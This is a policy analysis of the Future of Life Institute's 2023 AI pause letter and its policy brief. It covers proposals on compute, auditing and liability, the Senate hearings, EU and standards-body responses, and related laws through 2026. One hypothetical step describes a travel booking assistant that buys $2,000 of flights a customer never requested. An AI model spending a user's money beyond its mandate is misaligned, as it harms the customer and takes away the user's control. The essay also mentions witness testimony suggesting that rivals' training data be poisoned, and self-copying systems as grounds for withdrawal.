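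FLI proposed a stricter rule for professionals who already owe a legal duty of loyalty, such as lawyers and financial advisers. If they used AI, they would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it met comparable standards of loyalty and care, or take responsibility for any breach. Probably no language model could have met that test in 2023, so in practice the professional would have remained liable, which seems sensible.

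### One model through the whole scheme

Suppose a laboratory plans a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, in a country that has adopted all seven recommendations.

1. The laboratory tries to rent thousands of chips from a cloud provider, which checks who it is.
2. Before it gets access, the laboratory completes a risk assessment. It covers what customers further down the chain might do with the model and how the laboratory will check those customers.
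3. Training starts. If the laboratory had skipped the assessment, the chips would alert the regulator. The laboratory also puts a watermark in the model.
4. Accredited auditors test the finished model. Suppose they find that it gives useful help with a biological weapon. The laboratory has to fix this and disclose the remaining risk before it can get a certificate.
5. The laboratory releases the model through a travel company's booking assistant. The assistant tells customers that it is an AI, and discloses any commercial reason for preferring one airline.
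6. The assistant buys $2,000 of non-refundable flights that a customer never requested. The customer can claim the full sum from either company without proving carelessness. Nothing in the brief makes the certificate a defence.

The recommendations complement one another. Compute controls identify the developer, auditors look for dangers before the public is exposed to them, and liability gives the developer a reason to look for dangers the auditors missed. But almost every step depends on something governments and companies had not yet created in April 2023, including accredited auditors, chips that report on their use and a regulator able to respond.

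FLI admitted that its recommendations "may not be fully achievable within a six month window", a milder form of the concession in its FAQ. It argued that a pause "would hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. But after six months, laboratories could resume training before most of the scheme was in place, and FLI didn't recommend what governments should do then.

### Auditing, compute and liability rules in 2026

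By late 2026, several laws and bills resembled parts of the brief. This is weak evidence that the brief influenced them, because FLI said its recommendations largely reflected a broader consensus among AI policy experts.

Auditing has moved furthest in the US states. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, annual audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The law is much weaker than FLI's recommendation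 because a developer doesn't need a certificate to release a model.

A bill in Congress comes closer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months. The assessments would cover internal use of models, which FLI's pre-deployment audits would have missed. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much weaker standard than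 the pause letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had objected to the audit rules in an earlier draft. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the new bill, the first time it had supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was still in committee that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

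In both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the same arrangement for licensed verifiers, because a verifier that wants business has a reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged a developer's safety. FLI had asked for accredited auditors without considering who would choose or pay them.

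Even a well-chosen auditor can't yet do everything FLI assumed in the brief. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Most outside assessments in January 2026 still relied on public information and products. A law written to FLI's specification in 2023 would have required certificates that auditors had little means of backing up.

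The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, more than three years after the brief. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists duties that include documentation and, for the most advanced models, measures against large-scale harm, but not certification by an outside auditor. Chatbots now have to identify themselves and deepfakes need labels, much as FLI recommended. Enforcement may be weak, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare also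 describes a proposal to delay the rules for high-risk systems, on which FLI modelled its proposed audits, to as late as December 2027.

FLI didn't give a number for its compute threshold, but the Illinois law and the federal bill both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³, so by FLI's ratio of GPT-4's compute to GPT-3's, GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵, and the new threshold is four or five times higher. Developers who cross it have duties to publish and report, but they don't need permission to use the chips. The federal bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve.

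Chip-level controls have advanced mainly as a way to keep chips from China. The proposed Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, such as periodic location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the measure was expected to join the Senate's annual defence bill. Engineers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). But a chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is training. For workloads, the bill would only require the government to study ways to verify them, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

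Lawmakers now address leaks through security and reporting requirements. The federal bill would require developers to report any theft of a model's parameters within 72 hours, while Illinois requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Liability has changed more in Europe than in the US. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and Covington (2025) explains that it now covers AI and other software. The directive is narrower than FLI's proposal because it requires a defective product and doesn't create a general claim for harm to society. In the US, a year after the letter, FLI still complained of "little-to-no legal liability" when people misuse companies' AI systems to harm others. Some later proposals would use audits to reduce liability. A failed California bill would have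 shielded developers that met an accredited body's standards, and Connecticut is setting up a pilot in which certification helps a company in court. The federal bill would protect the verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed.

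## How Congress and European lawmakers responded, and how the newsletter told it

Jones opened the April issue with an item headed "Open Letter Impact!" that cited three official responses as evidence. Twelve European lawmakers had called for new AI rules, three international standards bodies had called for dialogue, and US senators and expert witnesses had "discussed" the letter at a hearing on AI in defence. All three events happened, but there is no sign that anyone involved endorsed a pause. At the Senate hearing, everyone who commented on the idea rejected it or doubted it could work.

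### The Senate hearing of 19 April

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was about how the Department of Defense could make better use of AI. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee, brought up the letter. He called the signatories "fairly well-respected", but argued that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He then asked the three witnesses whether other countries would consider stopping, and what would happen if only the US slowed down.

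- Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, thought it "close to impossible" to negotiate an international pause that anyone could verify. He also doubted that the US would use the time well enough for democracies to lead on norms and standards.
- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from the US having given up its advantage. China already required generative models to display "socialist characteristics", he said, and he did not want such models to become the world's standard.
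- Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause impracticable. He expected rivals to carry on, leaving the US behind in cybersecurity and military uses and with less influence over ethics.

Eric Schmitt, another Republican, told the witnesses, "There is not going to be a pause." In his view the US could only choose whether to lead.

"Discussed" is therefore accurate but badly incomplete. The trade publication TechTarget put the main point in its headline, *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.* Jones could fairly have added that two of the three witnesses worked for technology companies and urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, though Matheny's objections are harder to discount on those grounds.

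### China, verification and the use of six months

Rounds treated the letter as a call for the US to stop developing AI in general. He then asked about armed drones that, by his account, had chosen their own targets in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Such weapons didn't depend on the systems FLI wanted to stop. Lospinoso's worry about military uses has the same weakness, but it is partly relevant because a stronger general-purpose model might help with cyberattacks, which Matheny feared.

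Sankar's testimony partly supports FLI's reply that six months was too short for another country to catch up. If nothing useful can happen at home in six months, a rival probably can't gain much either. But Sankar also claimed that breakthroughs were arriving every two days. At that pace, a six-month halt could mean losing a lot of progress, though it could also help people writing safety rules.

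Matheny's point about verification is harder to answer, because FLI itself had asked for a "public and verifiable" pause. The US government could have done a good deal of checking at home. Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models above a certain size. The US had no such power over Chinese laboratories. Controls built into chips might eventually help, but Matheny listed them among "potential moonshots" for research. In April 2023, a verifiable pause was therefore realistic at most among American companies and perhaps those of close allies, and FLI needed the US lead to be large enough to last through the pause.

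The Future of Life Institute (FLI) preferred to bring China into the negotiations. In its September newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI warned the organisers of Britain's AI Safety Summit against creating a contest between the West and China. It also reported that Britain had invited China, "as encouraged by FLI". The invitation was a sensible first step, but it fell far short of an agreement to let foreigners inspect data centres.

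Matheny also offered the best argument for a pause made that day. When Schmitt asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny said he feared new cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences. He thought the most likely source was a model stolen from the US or built with American technology. The strongest argument for a pause, he said, was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together" before adversaries stole their models. This turns Rounds's objection into a reason to pause, because a stronger American model also strengthens China if China can steal it. It also gives the six months the definite purpose Sankar had found missing. FLI had not put this argument in the letter, and Jones did not pass it on.

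Nor did Jones report how much of FLI's policy programme Matheny supported. FLI had published its policy brief a week earlier, and Matheny independently or otherwise asked for several of the same things:

- a licensing regime covering large models and the compute used to train them;
- checks by cloud providers on who their customers are;
- security guarantees before companies deploy the most capable systems;
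- research into chips that would block the training of large models without safeguards.

He ended by comparing AI systems to co-pilots in training, who should have to earn a pilot's licence. Sankar said he would welcome regulation, and Lospinoso thought it was "unfortunately" needed. Joe Manchin, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked all three for recommendations within 30 to 60 days so that senators could start on legislation.

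Matheny's aims differed from FLI's. He wanted the US to stay ahead, and suggested slowing other countries' progress, for example by poisoning the data their models learn from. FLI could cite him in support of licensing and monitoring, but not international restraint.

### The European lawmakers and the standards bodies

On Monday 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) published a letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" in FLI's letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". All twelve were working on the EU's AI Act. They came from five political groups and included the two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei.

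The twelve said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". That is a generous reading of a letter whose first demand was to stop training. They made five requests or commitments of their own:

1. The AI Act would include rules for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes.
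2. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden would call a world summit on AI.
3. EU and US officials would draft an agenda for the summit at their next trade and technology meeting.
4. Democratic countries would consider how to govern very powerful AI, and other countries would exercise "restraint and responsibility".
5. Companies would do more to make their models safe, be more open with regulators and keep control of what they built.

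The twelve lawmakers came closest to a pause with the word "restraint", which they applied to governments without giving a date, a limit or a type of system. Tudorache was blunter in public. Fox News quoted him calling FLI's demand "unnecessarily alarmist", though he also described it as "another signal" that politicians should take the issue seriously.

Jones listed the lawmakers' requests accurately but left out their disagreement. The claim that FLI's letter had "spurred" them is only partly right. They wrote that the spread of powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the past year had made them reconsider their work, and that they "took note" of the letter in that context. The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*, a Reuters story, also mentioned FLI's letter as background and led with the lawmakers' own worry that AI was developing faster than expected.

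The standards bodies were even less committal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) write technical standards for industry worldwide. Hi-Network's *IEC, ISO, and ITU respond to open letter asking for a pause* (2023) reported their joint reply on 6 April. They pointed to their existing work on AI and argued that standards could provide "appropriate guardrails", according to Digital Watch's *IEC, ISO, and ITU respond to open letter asking for a pause*. They closed by inviting others to help write standards and encourage their use. Digital Watch does not report whether they supported or opposed the pause itself.

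Jones described this reply fairly, but it is weak evidence of impact because the three organisations were using a widely reported letter to promote their existing work. That work overlaps with FLI's request for shared safety protocols, but they did not suggest that anyone stop training while they wrote the protocols.

### Licences instead of a pause

Support for regulation was much stronger at the next hearing. On 16 May, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had joined the call for a six-month pause (Fortune, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, opened with a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He and several colleagues said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

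In his opening statement, published in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Marcus warned of "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility" and weak regulation. He asked for independent scientists to examine AI systems before their wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and perhaps for an international AI safety body. These measures could control what companies released without a general halt to training.

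Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pushed the idea furthest. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too and whether a new agency should be able to revoke it. Altman and Marcus both supported licensing by an agency, and Altman agreed that it should "clearly" be able to revoke licences. Montgomery thought that some tools might need licences but that existing regulators could issue them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators, from both parties, who supported a federal AI agency.

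Licensing was easier than a pause for senators and OpenAI to support. A regulator with licensing powers could stop one model for as long as necessary and let others proceed, whereas a pause would stop every developer for a fixed time, whether or not its next model was dangerous. But licensing left the hard part for later, because the regulator would need a test for deciding which models to refuse.

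Altman told the senators under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. This appeared close to what FLI wanted from the company, but Altman was describing OpenAI's plans rather than making a commitment to its rivals, and nobody outside the company was checking. His statement also did not rule out a model between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

FLI had no witness at the hearing, but it had sent a memorandum dated 15 May, which Blumenthal entered into the official record. FLI was evidently trying to reach the subcommittee directly, but the memorandum is little evidence of influence. It takes up about three pages of a record of nearly 1,500, most of which is a single report by another organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

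### Europe and extinction in the May and June issues

In the May issue, Jones told subscribers almost none of this, giving the hearing one sentence that named the witnesses and the topic. Jones left out the support for licensing, Marcus's signature on the pause letter and FLI's memorandum. The issue mentioned the letter only in passing, in an item about a talk Tegmark had given to a German think tank.

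The lead item was instead about the EU, where two committees of the European Parliament had passed a version of the AI Act that covered general-purpose AI systems. Jones was "delighted", and it was a more substantial success than anything FLI could report from Washington. But Jones mentioned that FLI had argued in a 2021 position paper for covering these systems, two years before the pause letter. The letter may have helped, as Tudorache's remark suggests, but FLI's earlier lobbying and the arrival of ChatGPT are at least as likely to explain the change.

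The May issue's second item was a statement on extinction risk, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. In one sentence, its signatories called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. (Jones wrote "nuclear weapons or climate change", but the statement mentions pandemics and not climate change.) Some people who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, signed this statement. It was also much easier to sign, because signatories expressed a concern without asking any company or government to do anything in particular, including pause. FLI welcomed the statement and published its own list of next steps.

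The Future of Life Institute did not mention the pause letter in its June newsletter. It reported that the full European Parliament had passed its draft of the AI Act, and that Stanford researchers had found significant gaps when they compared ten AI companies' practices with the draft rules. Its only item on Congress was that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had announced a "SAFE Innovation" framework to guide the first comprehensive US rules on AI, along with "AI Insight Forums" where experts would advise lawmakers.

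Schumer announced a plan for preparing legislation, and nothing in FLI's account suggests that it included a pause. The first forum met on 13 September, nearly six months after the letter, with more than a dozen technology executives. FLI reported the forum without criticism, and in the same issue it warned the British summit's organisers against "letting tech companies write the legislation".

### The July hearing and FLI's work in Washington

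Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July, and two of the three witnesses had much closer ties to FLI than those at the earlier hearing. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had advised on the pause letter, and Russell was also an external adviser to FLI. The third witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

In his written testimony, published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), Russell asked for a new agency, licences for AI providers and a register of hardware, software and possibly large training runs, but not for a pause. Developers would have to show that a system met safety criteria before selling it. If it then copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people, they would have to withdraw it. He thought this was hardly radical, as there were already far more regulations on sandwiches than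 on AI.

Russell's reasoning is still close to the letter's. He wrote that moving further towards artificial general intelligence with such weak technical understanding was likely to create "unacceptable risk". But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threatened humanity's existence. This is a serious problem for the letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and it explains why he proposed minimum requirements. He acknowledged that a system could meet all of them and still be dangerous.

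FLI asked for more. In a statement issued the same day, Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI*, set out five principles for Congress:

1. the legal and technical means for the federal government to impose an immediate pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4;
2. registration of large groups of computing resources;
3. rigorous audits for risks and bias;
4. licences for deploying powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving them safe, secure and ethical;
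5. clear limits on risks that are intolerable in any circumstances.

The laboratories had not stopped by July, so Aguirre asked Congress to make the letter's fallback, a moratorium, possible. This was more realistic about the laboratories' incentives, but it did not address the problem Matheny had raised of checking other countries. Aguirre also put a new emphasis on licences, using language that senators had taken up in May, whereas FLI's April brief had called for certificates from auditors.

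Aguirre weakened the statement by claiming that "the world's leading experts agree" on a pause. Many did, but Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had publicly opposed a pause, and Russell had just advised the Senate without asking for one. Aguirre also cited polls as evidence of public support.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s statement was its clearest demand for a government-imposed pause since the letter, but newsletter subscribers could easily have missed it. The July issue summarised the hearing in two sentences about the witnesses' concerns and linked to "our statement", without mentioning the pause or any of the five principles. It gave far more space to the Hollywood strikes and FLI's new film about nuclear weapons.

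No FLI staff member testified at any of the three hearings. The institute's visible work in Washington consisted of the memorandum, the July statement and the efforts of Landon Klein, its director of US policy, whom Reuters quoted in May and who spoke to NBC about Schumer's first forum. In October 2023, FLI joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in an open letter titled "AI Licensing for a Better Future", which asked for three specific US policies. The title was much closer to the senators' discussion than to the March letter.

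### After the six months

The six months the letter asked for ended on 22 September 2023. In its September issue, sent to more than 40,000 subscribers, FLI credited the letter with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI", but admitted that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. FLI was much franker here than in the April issue, and followed this with a video urging US lawmakers to regulate.

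Later calls for restraint have asked for different things. In its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The ban has no fixed length, but it would end once there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. The pause letter had no such rule for ending. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate stop. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training and making laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger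 model to help build the next. The wait would be compulsory and could recur with each big advance, but it is shorter than FLI's six months, and Amodei opposes a general pause.
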